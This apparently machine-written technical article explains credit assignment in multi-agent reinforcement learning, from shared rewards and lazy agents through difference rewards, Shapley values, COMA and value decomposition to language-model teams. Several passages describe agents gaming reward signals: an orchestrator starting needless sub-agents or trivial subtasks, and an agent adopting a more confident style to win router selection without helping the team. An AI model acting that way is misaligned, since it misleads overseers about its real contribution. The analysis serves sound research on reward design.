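# Credit assignment in multi-agent learning and its safety implications

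## Why a shared reward does not show what each agent did

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to an outcome. It arises wherever several decision-makers work towards one result and only the result is scored. A football team wins or loses as a team, a network of traffic lights is scored on the total traffic that gets through the city, and a group of AI programs that splits up a software project either delivers working software or does not. The score alone is a poor guide to whose behaviour should change to improve the team.

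Engineers were working on credit assignment in the 1990s, and it has since entered the AI safety literature. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They give credit assignment as one of three instances of miscoordination, which is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one short paragraph, they write that when other agents are also learning, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad outcome, especially in a complex environment. They add that agents with different owners may never have trained together, and so must carry over what they learned with other partners. The paper then lists three research directions: communication, norms and conventions, and agents that model one another. All three help agents coordinate, but none addresses which agent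 earned the team's result. Answering that requires looking at how training works.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In multi-agent learning, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a game, the controller of one traffic light, or a language model that can run code. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. The rule usually involves chance, giving every available action some probability in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happened. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. The training algorithm isn't given the right answer, so it has to try actions and compare results.

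Policy gradient methods do this in the most direct way. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the actions and the reward, and then changes the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give the standard formula. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and J(θ) for its average reward, the update follows

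∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes a more likely. Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking a in s, and E is an average over episodes. Q is not known in advance, so the simplest algorithm uses the reward actually received, which equals Q on average but is noisy in any one episode.

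Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. Suppose every episode scores between 90 and 110. Raw rewards would then make every action taken more likely, good or bad, and the useful differences between rewards would be small by comparison. With a baseline of 100, actions become more likely after episodes that score above 100 and less likely after episodes that score below it. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. The baseline may depend on the situation, and even on what the other agents did. If it is the agent's average result in the same situation, the remainder is called the advantage, which is how much better the action did than that average.

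The simplest way to train a team is with a shared reward. Every agent receives the full team score and makes the update above as if its own actions alone had produced the score.

### Which step, whose step, and who was at fault

Credit assignment covers two questions that are easy to confuse. When a single player wins a game after sixty moves, the question of which moves mattered is one of credit over time. Credit across agents is the question of whose move mattered, and it arises even in a task that has only one time step.

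Most recent work on credit assignment for language models divides credit among steps over time rather than among agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment in language-model training from January 2024 to the end of July 2026. Of the 56 core methods it covers, only four are multi-agent. Language-model agents commonly take ten to a hundred or more turns over a task, and when the whole run gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

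Assigning credit during training also differs from assigning blame after a failure. A training signal can be badly wrong in any single episode and still be useful, provided the errors cancel out over thousands of episodes. Failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and the step at which a failed run went wrong, is usually based on a single run, so its errors can't cancel out. Hammond and colleagues also separate the two, listing "accountability diffusion" under ethical implications rather than with miscoordination.

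### A worked example: N agents and one score

Suppose each of the N agents on a team makes one decision, which adds either 0 or 1 to the team's score. At the start of training, each agent is equally likely to add 0 or 1. Adding 1 is better, so the only question is how fast the agents can learn to do it.

Each agent's choice changes the score by 1, which is the effect the algorithm has to detect. The other N−1 agents also change the score. Each adds a variance of 1/4, so their combined contribution has a standard deviation of √(N−1)/2. This is 0.5 for a team of two, or half the size of the effect, and rises to 5 for a team of 101, or five times the effect.

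In the policy gradient calculation, θ is the agent's probability of adding 1, which starts at 0.5, and the baseline is the team's average score, N/2. The update is 2 × (score − N/2) when the agent added 1 and −2 × (score − N/2) when it added 0. In each episode, this equals 1 plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation √(N−1). The 1 is the true gradient, since a small increase in θ raises the expected score by the same amount. On average, then, the shared reward moves every agent's θ in the right direction, and by the same amount whatever the size of the team.

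Only the error grows with the number of agents, N. With 101 agents its standard deviation is 10, and a single episode pushes the agent's policy in the right direction only about 54% of the time. Averaging over episodes reduces the error slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Reducing it to half the size of the signal takes 4(N−1) episodes: 4 for a team of two, 400 for a team of 101, and 4,000 for a team of 1,001. These figures already include the benefit of the baseline, without which the variance for 101 agents would be 10,301 instead of 100. But a fixed baseline cannot remove the effect of what the other agents happened to do in a given episode.

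*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in agents that see only part of their surroundings. Such an agent receives "spurious" rewards for things its teammates did out of its sight, and training then reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time.

The linear growth also appears outside the toy case. Kuba and colleagues compare the usual shared-reward update with an idealised one that averages out the other agents' actions, and prove that the extra variance is at most proportional to the number of other agents. This is only an upper limit, so the noise may grow more slowly. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the variance in a one-step game simple enough to calculate the exact gradient. Each agent places one unit of demand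 on one of several resources, and all agents share the cost of congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, which is a little worse than proportional.

Yang and Liu also trained teams to place computing jobs on servers. With two agents, two standard policy-gradient methods did about as well as the method they propose. With ten, the standard methods scored about −29, compared with −9.7 for the proposed method (closer to zero is better), even though they trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Some of that gap may come from the engineering model of the servers that guides the proposed method, so the gap can't be attributed to noise alone.

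Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same toy problem to prove that even a cleverer learning algorithm could not get round the problem in the worst case. Each of n agents has two actions, one of which is right and earns 1, and the learner sees only the team's average. The average can take only n+1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n+1)^m different records, and a learner that relies on those records can end up with at most that many different policies. But the learner has to distinguish 2^n possible combinations of right actions, so the number of trials must grow roughly in proportion to n. If the learner can see each agent's own reward, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

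Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights, where learning from a single city-wide score might take on the order of 100,000 days. The bound is linear in the number of lights only up to a logarithmic factor, and the formula itself guarantees only that learning takes at least about 2,800 days. More capable learners cannot escape this limit by interpreting the score better. They need other information, such as prior knowledge of the task or a record of what each agent did. This limit is relevant to the view of Hammond and colleagues, who think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will ease as AI systems become more capable.

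Learning from a shared reward can be harder still when the reward is not a sum of the agents' contributions. In an appendix, Lowe and colleagues analyze a team that earns 1 only if all N agents choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. From a random start, a single episode gives an update in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is about one in a thousand for ten agents. Otherwise the reward is zero and the policies don't change. The variance of the update falls as the team grows, but the average update falls faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the better measure of the difficulty, gets worse.

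### The lazy agent

Training on more episodes takes longer but will average out noise, though it won't necessarily fix the problem of the lazy agent, a team member that learns to contribute little while the team's reward stays high.

Sunehag and colleagues explain how a shared reward can leave one agent doing almost nothing. Two agents start learning together, and one happens to find a useful policy first. The other is still exploring, which means trying actions whose value is unknown, and its attempts get in its partner's way. The team's reward drops when the second agent explores, so training makes it explore less. In their example, a two-player soccer team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores, and one player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

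This is different from noise. Suppose the stronger player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker from 10%. Every shot the weaker player takes in the other's place then loses the team 0.2 goals on average. The shared reward reflects that loss accurately, and a million more games would only confirm it. But it doesn't reflect that the weaker player might have improved with practice, or that a team with two good scorers might beat a team with one. "The right way on average" therefore means right given how well everybody plays at the moment.

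Pooling all the information did not solve this problem in Sunehag and colleagues' experiments. The lazy agent still appeared in the fully centralised set-up, where a single learner saw both agents' observations and picked both agents' actions. It also appeared in one version of their proposed remedy, value decomposition, which learns a separate value function for each agent so that the functions together predict the team's reward. This happened in a task where two agents had to fetch objects through a single narrow corridor, presumably because a clumsy agent there blocks its partner. The problem went away when the two agents shared one neural network, since whatever one agent learned, the other learned too. Sharing a network had a drawback in a different task, where one agent's rewards were ten times the size of the other's.

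A lazy agent is awkward for anyone who has to judge a trained team, because the team's score can look perfectly healthy.

### Two tests for a credit signal

A designer can compute a different signal for each agent instead of giving every agent the raw team score, but then needs a way to tell a good signal from a bad one. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) give two tests in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*.

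*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* assesses reward signals by two properties. A system is "factored" if, whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs, that agent's signal rises exactly when the team's score rises. "Learnability" measures how noisy the signal is, by dividing its sensitivity to the agent's own behaviour by its sensitivity to everyone else's. A shared reward always makes the system factored, because each agent's signal is the team's score. But its learnability is low, and Tumer and Wolpert note that it gets lower as the team grows.

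Wolpert and colleagues tested three reward signals on 168 simulated agents, each of which picks one night of the week to visit a bar. A night is worth most to the group when six agents attend, and less with fewer or more. With the shared reward, the agents reached the best possible outcome after 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and after 6,500 weeks when all seven did. With a difference reward (the team's reward minus what it would have been had that agent stayed at home), they reached it five times faster when one night counted and more than thirty times faster when all seven did.

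The third signal split each night's reward evenly among the agents who came, so each agent's share depended only on the night it chose. Results were very poor and got worse over time. When only one night counts, every agent does better by going on that night, and the resulting crowd destroys the reward. When all seven nights counted, the group in a typical run earned 13.05 at week 2,000 under the difference reward, 6.01 under the shared reward and 3.25 under the even split. The shared reward did better than the even split, despite being noisier, because it was aligned with the group's reward.

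Tumer and Wolpert observe that the two tests typically conflict, because a signal that accounts for an agent's effect on all the others is complicated and therefore hard to learn from. Even a signal that does well on both tests does not rule out a lazy agent, because the first test covers only changes by one agent while the rest stay as they are. A team can reach a point where no such change helps but a joint change would.

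## Estimating each agent's contribution to a shared reward

Suppose two reviewers check code that contains one bug. In one version of the task, the team earns a reward of 1 if either reviewer catches the bug. In the other, both have to catch it, perhaps because a fix needs two approvals. The team gets a single reward in both versions, and the methods in this section turn it into a separate signal for each reviewer.

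### Difference rewards

In the bar experiment, the difference reward compared an agent's choice with staying at home. Any other default action can take that place. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write the general form as

D_a = r(s, u) − r(s, (u_−a, c_a))

Here s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, u_−a is that list without agent a's action, and c_a is a's default action. The designer records the team's actions and reward, replaces agent a's action with c_a, works out what the team would then have earned, and subtracts that from the actual reward. This is repeated for each agent, so a team of N agents takes N extra evaluations.

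The subtracted term does not depend on what agent a did, so any change in a's action that raises D_a raises the team's reward by the same amount, whichever default is chosen. The subtraction also removes much of the noise in a shared reward, because the other agents' contributions appear in both terms.

For the reviewers, the natural default is to miss the bug. Suppose one catch is enough for the team to earn its reward of 1. If only one reviewer catches the bug, that reviewer's difference reward is 1 and the other's is 0. If both catch it, each gets 0, because the other's catch would have been enough. If both catches are necessary and both reviewers succeed, each gets 1, so their rewards sum to 2 even though the team earned 1. A difference reward measures how much the result depended on one agent, given what the others did. This makes it the right guide to whether that agent should change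 its behavior, but it does not measure the agent's share of the result. Reading it as a share would wrongly suggest, when both reviewers get 0, that neither caught the bug.

The choice of default action affects how fast the agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, returned to the bar problem and compared three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and a fictional "average" action that spreads one agent's attendance evenly over the week. All three give an aligned signal. In the companion paper *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, which reports runs with 60 agents, the average action did well however many nights each agent had to pick. Staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights rose, and attending every night did poorly when agents picked only a few. The average action, the best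 of the three, also needed the most information, because it requires the attendance for all seven nights, while an agent whose default is to stay at home needs to know only how many others came on the nights it picked.

Evaluating the altered outcome is easy in the bar problem, where a formula gives the reward for any attendance. Most tasks have no such formula. In a task with many steps, the changed action also alters what happens afterwards, so evaluating it requires rerunning the rest of the episode from that point. Foerster and colleagues note that this is possible in simple simulators that can restart from any state, but not in the video game StarCraft or in the real world. Difference rewards remain in use where the calculation is feasible. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), which uses Wolpert and Tumer's name for them, "Wonderful Life Utility", describes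 them as widely deployed for credit assignment.

### Shapley values

People who want shares that add up to the total usually turn to the Shapley value, which L. S. Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. It is an agent's added value averaged over every order in which the team could be assembled. *Shapley Q-value* (2019), which applies the idea to multi-agent learning, gives the formula for agent i in a team of N:

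Sh_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that leaves out agent i. Here |C| is the number of agents in the group, and v(C) is the reward the group would earn by itself. The factorial factor is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Two reviewers can arrive in only two orders. When one catch is enough and both reviewers make it, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each averages ½. When both catches are necessary, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again averages ½. In both cases, the shares sum to the team's reward. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists the conditions that only this rule satisfies together: the shares add up to the total, members who make no difference get nothing, relabelling the members doesn't change anyone's share, and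 each member's share in two games combined equals the sum of its shares in each.

The exact calculation requires working out what every possible group of agents would have earned. A team of N agents contains 2^N − 1 such groups, which is three for the two reviewers and more than a million for 20 agents. *Shapley Q-value* proposes an approximation to reduce this computation.

A fair share can also be a poor training signal. Suppose one catch is enough and one reviewer has made it. If the other reviewer catches the bug too, the second reviewer's Shapley value rises from 0 to ½ while the team's reward stays at 1, so training on Shapley values would reward duplicated work. If a designer wants both reviewers to catch every bug, the team's reward should include a bonus for the second catch. The Shapley value can also give ½ both to a reviewer the team could have done without and to one it needed,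 whereas their difference rewards are 0 and 1.

### COMA

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) is Foerster and colleagues' method for getting the benefits of a difference reward without a simulator or a default action. It relies on a central critic, a neural network that learns from experience to predict the team's future reward from the full situation and every agent's action. COMA uses the critic only during training, and afterward each agent acts on its own observations.

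To credit one agent, the algorithm keeps the other agents' actions as they were and has the critic predict the reward for each action the agent could have taken. It averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action. The result is the counterfactual baseline, and subtracting it from the prediction for the action actually taken gives the agent's advantage:

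A_a = Q(s, u) − Σ_u′ π_a(u′ | τ_a) · Q(s, (u_−a, u′))

In this formula, τ_a is everything agent a has seen and done so far, and u′ runs over its possible actions. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one prediction for each of agent a's possible actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of the 100,000 needed to give every combination of actions its own output.

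In this example, two reviewers each catch a bug half the time, and the team earns 1 if either catches it and 0 otherwise. If the partner missed the bug, the baseline is 0.5 and a catch has an advantage of +0.5. If the partner caught it, the team earns 1 either way, so the baseline is 1 and both actions have an advantage of 0. The table compares the signals that one reviewer would receive. The second column of numbers shows the signals from an ordinary policy gradient with a fixed baseline of 0.75, the team's average reward.

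| What happened | Team's reward | Reward minus 0.75 | Difference reward | Shapley value | COMA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both caught it | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Only this reviewer caught it | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Only the partner caught it | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither caught it | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the fixed baseline, a reviewer who misses the bug gets +0.25 whenever the partner catches it, so training reinforces the miss. This error cancels out in the long run, because a catch averages +0.25 and a miss averages −0.25, exactly as under COMA. COMA removes the variation around those averages that comes from whether the partner happens to catch the bug. It leaves the average update unchanged, as does any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Foerster and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that the probabilities of an agent's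 actions always sum to 1. When the policy changes, the changes in those probabilities must therefore sum to 0, so a term that is the same for all of the agent's actions drops out.

COMA is closely related to the difference reward. If we take each difference reward and subtract its average over the reviewer's possible actions, the default-action term cancels out and we get the COMA column. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing the difference with a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed a signal of the same form, the "Aristocrat Utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action. They found that using this signal as the agent's reward is circular, because the reward changes the agent's behavior and therefore its average action, so the signal no longer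 matches the agent. COMA avoids this problem by using the average only as a baseline.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. To isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, they also trained agents with a central critic and an ordinary baseline. COMA won more often than this version in all four battles: 87% versus 83% with three marines, 81% versus 71% with five marines, 82% versus 76% with five wraiths, and 47% versus 39% with a mixed team. The gains are modest, and the 95% intervals overlap in three of the four battles. The central critic made a bigger difference. When each agent instead learned a critic of the same kind from its own observations, the win rates in the same four battles were 56%, 58%, 57% and 19%. In the mixed battle, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of games, more than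 any learning method's average.

COMA's credit estimates depend on the accuracy of its critic, and Foerster and colleagues expected central critics to become harder to train as teams grow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with a central language model that splits the team's reward into a number for each agent, then uses those numbers to train ordinary policy networks. The method far outperformed earlier ones on foraging, warehouse and space-assembly tasks. It needs neither a default action nor a simulator, but a split based on judgement carries no general guarantee of alignment. For example, a language model that gave each of two successful reviewers half the reward would be rewarding duplicated work, just as the Shapley value does.

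### Value decomposition

Value decomposition requires no altered outcomes at all. In the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, the prediction of the team's reward is a plain sum of the agents' separate value functions:

Q_total = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Each term depends only on one agent's history of observations, h, and its action, a. No agent has its own reward, so the algorithm compares the sum of these terms with the team's reward and uses the error to adjust all the individual networks at once.

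After this joint training, the agents can act separately. The team's total value is the sum of the agents' values, so it is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value. With ten agents and ten actions each, this takes 100 comparisons, while searching all the combinations would take ten billion.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) observed in *QMIX* that a sum is more restrictive than necessary. Agents that each choose their own highest-valued action still maximize the team's value as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. QMIX therefore feeds the individual values into a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Other networks produce those weights from the full state of the game, so the values can combine differently in different situations. Both VDN and QMIX assume that the team's value depends on the individual values in a particular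 way, and the credit they assign is reliable only when that assumption holds.

The reviewers' task is a mild test of an additive fit. Suppose one catch is enough and each reviewer catches the bug half the time. The best additive fit then predicts a reward of 1.25 for two catches, 0.75 for one and 0.25 for none, while the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. These predictions are wrong, but each reviewer's value is still higher for a catch than for a miss, so both choose the right action. QMIX can represent the true rewards because a catch never lowers the reward.

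The individual values are easy to mistake for contributions. Adding 5 to one reviewer's values and subtracting 5 from the other's leaves every total and every choice unchanged, so we can't tell who contributed more by comparing their levels. Rashid and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an agent's Q does not estimate any expected reward.

### A game that defeats both

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a one-step game that violates the assumptions of VDN and QMIX. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both choose A, loses 12 if exactly one does, and earns 0 otherwise. The table shows each payoff, followed in brackets by the value from the best additive fit when both agents try all three actions equally often.

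| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 (−6.22) | −12 (−4.89) | −12 (−4.89) |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |

The best outcome in the game has the lowest fitted value. An additive function gives each agent a single value for A, regardless of what its partner plays. An agent that plays A usually has a partner playing something else, which lowers A's value, so the agents avoid A and receive 0. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on 20,000 steps of random play, it assigned −5.42 to both agents playing A and −3.51 to both playing B, and its agents chose C and B.

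QMIX fails because an agent's better action depends on what its partner plays. If the partner plays A, choosing A earns 20 points more than choosing B, but if the partner plays B, it earns 12 points less. QMIX's mixing network never lowers the total when an individual value rises, so it must rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does and cannot represent this reversal. In the experiment, QMIX assigned −8.08 to every outcome in which at least one agent played A, close to the average of −8 for those five payoffs.

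Better credit for individual actions would not help the team here. Under the same random play, COMA's advantage for A averages −0.89, and the difference reward for A, with B as the default, averages −1.33. Both estimates are accurate, because A is a bad choice for an agent whose partner plays it a third of the time. A becomes the better choice only when the partner plays it more than 37.5% of the time, and training makes both agents play it less often. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization.

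Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, adds a joint value network that is free of both restrictions. The individual values have to sum to the joint value only at the best combination of actions. For other combinations, their sum may exceed the joint value but not fall below it. QTRAN learned to value joint A at 8.00 and chose it. Son and colleagues also tested the methods in a hunting game that rewards predators for catching prey together and penalizes a predator that catches it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey, so the problem also occurs outside payoff tables. At the highest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN failed too, and only a modified version succeeded.

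### Training on the team's reward alone

Around 2020, a much simpler approach caught up with these methods on their main benchmark. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that clips each update so that a single batch of experience can't change the policy too much. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, gave every agent the full team reward and a critic that saw only that agent's observations. This version, independent PPO (IPPO), does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. It won 80%, 60% and 90% of games on three of the hardest StarCraft maps, ahead of QMIX on each. Performance was poor without clipping, and lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect.

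*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on 23 maps and tuned QMIX as thoroughly as PPO. It also tested MAPPO, which gives the critic information about the whole battle but still trains every agent on the shared reward. IPPO did at least as well as QMIX on 21 of the 23 maps. The table shows median win rates on five hard maps.

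| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| corridor | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| MMM2 | 86.7% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

Some of these medians hide unreliable training. On the first map, IPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

These scores are old and come from small networks that learned a single game from scratch, but they changed the baseline that new methods have to beat. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) still uses IPPO as its primary baseline. The scores do not show that credit assignment is unimportant in general. The StarCraft teams were small enough, and the games took little enough compute to simulate, that millions of steps of experience could average out much of the noise. The agents also shared one network, which had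 fixed the lazy-agent problem in Sunehag and colleagues' experiments.

The maps may also lack the coordination problem that QTRAN was designed to solve. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that units in a battle can coordinate step by step, whereas agents in the payoff game must all change their actions at once. When the researchers tested IPPO on a hunting task that penalizes acting alone, it failed to overcome this problem, as many value decomposition methods do.

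Independent learning also did worse with more players in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Yu and colleagues found that IPPO's average score fell from 24.00 out of 25 with two players to 20.75 with five, slightly below VDN's 21.28. MAPPO scored 23.04 with five players, so a better-informed critic recovered most of the loss without any estimate of each player's contribution.

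## Training a team of language-model agents on one outcome

The agents in StarCraft and Hanabi choose from a short list of actions, whereas language-model agents write messages. No algorithm can list every message an agent might have written, which rules out COMA's exact average over alternatives. Runs also cost too much for a trainer to average out the noise in a shared reward over millions of them. So the trainer first has to decide which parts of the team should learn from the outcome.

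### What receives the credit

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, distinguishes eight units that can receive credit, from a single token (a word or part of a word) up to the whole team. Of the 84 works the survey covers, up to May 2026, 23 attach a training signal to agents, 10 to roles such as planner or checker, 8 to the orchestrator (the agent that divides a task, starts other agents and combines their work), 5 to turns and 2 to individual messages. Zhang picked the works by hand, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field. Assigning credit to smaller units gives more precise information about what to change, but the trainer must estimate each unit's credit from the same single outcome.

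The agent that gives the wrong answer is often not the one that should change. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-agent team in which the second agent answered "not mentioned" in three of four attempts at the same question. The second agent had handled its evidence correctly, but the first agent's search query had missed the relevant passage. Only the attempt with a better query succeeded. The method edits each agent's written instructions, called skills, and leaves the models' weights unchanged, so it assigns credit to a specific skill of a specific agent.

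Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoids dividing credit among its sub-agents by training only the orchestrator, which can start up to 100 of them. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treats their output as information the orchestrator receives, like the result of a web search. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives ambiguous credit and unstable training as the reasons. Credit is ambiguous because whether the final answer is correct does not show which sub-agents did their jobs.

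Freezing the sub-agents leaves the orchestrator with a problem of its own. Early in training it tends to do all the work itself, which the report calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore added two temporary rewards to the reward for the task:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete. The r_parallel term can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The r_finish term is meant to discourage this, although an orchestrator could presumably raise it by assigning trivial subtasks. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so only r_perf counts by the end. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work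 early and shifting the focus to task success later.

Moonshot also limits the length of a run by its "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the run has 31 critical steps. Adding idle sub-agents doesn't reduce that number, but splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps reduces it to 16.

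On broad search tasks, the trained team was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its accuracy (F1 score) rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The comparison is with a single agent, so it does not measure how much performance the team lost because its sub-agents could not learn.

### When a shared reward is enough

If every agent is to learn, the simplest option is still to give them all the team's reward. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models this way, with no leader, roles or turn order. The agents could message one another whenever they chose. For each problem, the algorithm runs eight separate teams and computes

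A = (R − average R of the eight teams) / standard deviation of R

Every token a team's members write gets that team's A as its advantage, so a useless message in a winning team gets the same credit as the message that led to the win. The method relies on comparing teams to remove such errors. Useless messages also appear in losing teams, so their credit tends to cancel over many problems.

In one task, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the full sorted list. Teams trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent only when that agent submitted a correct list, success fell to 13%. Teams trained to imitate successful runs succeeded 35% of the time.

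Agents rewarded individually had no incentive to send their numbers, because sending a number helps only the recipients. Over training, more and more of them read their teammates' numbers before sending anything, and many ended up never sending at all. The individual reward fails the first of Wolpert and Tumer's tests, because an action that helps the team does not increase the agent's own reward. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on having each agent broadcast its number once.

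In the second task, the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Shared and individual rewards did about equally well, with no significant difference. Reports from teammates helped each agent reach the exit, so individual rewards did not discourage cooperation. A shared reward is the safer choice for a trainer who doesn't know which kind of task the team will face.

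These results come from two tasks and one training run per condition, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Every team had four members during training. In the number-sharing task, the learned behavior carried over to teams of up to twelve, but every method struggled with sixteen.

Credit can be divided more finely when a team returns a list of findings than when its outcome is only yes or no. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a Shapley credit for tasks that return a list. The team's answer is the union of its members' claims, and a subgroup's value is the score its claims would earn alone. Suppose there are ten true findings, the score is the fraction found, and two of three members report the same finding while the third reports nothing. Rewarding members individually gives the two finders 0.1 each, and a shared reward gives all three 0.1.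 The Shapley value gives the two finders 0.05 each and the third member nothing but, as with the two reviewers, still rewards duplicated work.

If a team's score rewards the wrong behavior, no way of dividing it among the agents will fix that. He et al. work out when an agent should add a claim that has probability q of being true. If the score is the fraction of all true findings that the team reports, any claim with q above zero raises the expected score, so the team learns to guess. Under an F1 score, which also penalizes false claims, adding a claim helps only if q exceeds half the team's current score. At an F1 of 0.8, agents should report anything more than 40% likely to be true. If the score instead adds one point for each true claim and subtracts c points for each false one, the threshold is c/(1+c), or 75% when c is 3.

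He and colleagues also train agents without assigning credit from the team's outcome where they can. When each member holds private facts, the team's protocol can check whether a member's first message covers them, and the next version of the model trains on the messages that pass. Each member then gets its own pass or fail, but the method only works on tasks where such a check exists.

### Paying for contribution or for selection

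Many systems have several agents answer the same question and use a router to pick one answer. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show what is wrong with the winner-take-all rule, which rewards only the agent whose answer the router picked. In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a right answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus what agent 2 would earn alone.

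| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1, on average | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing and still receives 0.8. In every row, the rule gives agent 1 its contribution plus the reward that agent 2 lost by not being picked.

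The excess credit does no harm to training as long as agent 1 cannot affect it, but it becomes a bias when the router's choice depends on what the agents write. Suppose agent 1 finds a more confident style that raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9. If both answers are right, the team gains nothing, but agent 1's expected credit rises to 0.9, so training reinforces the style. If agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, the style lowers the team's expected reward from 0.2 to 0.1, but agent 1's credit stays at zero, so training does not discourage the style. More data would only reinforce the style more reliably. The shared reward is right on average in both cases, and its errors come from randomness in the other agents and the router.

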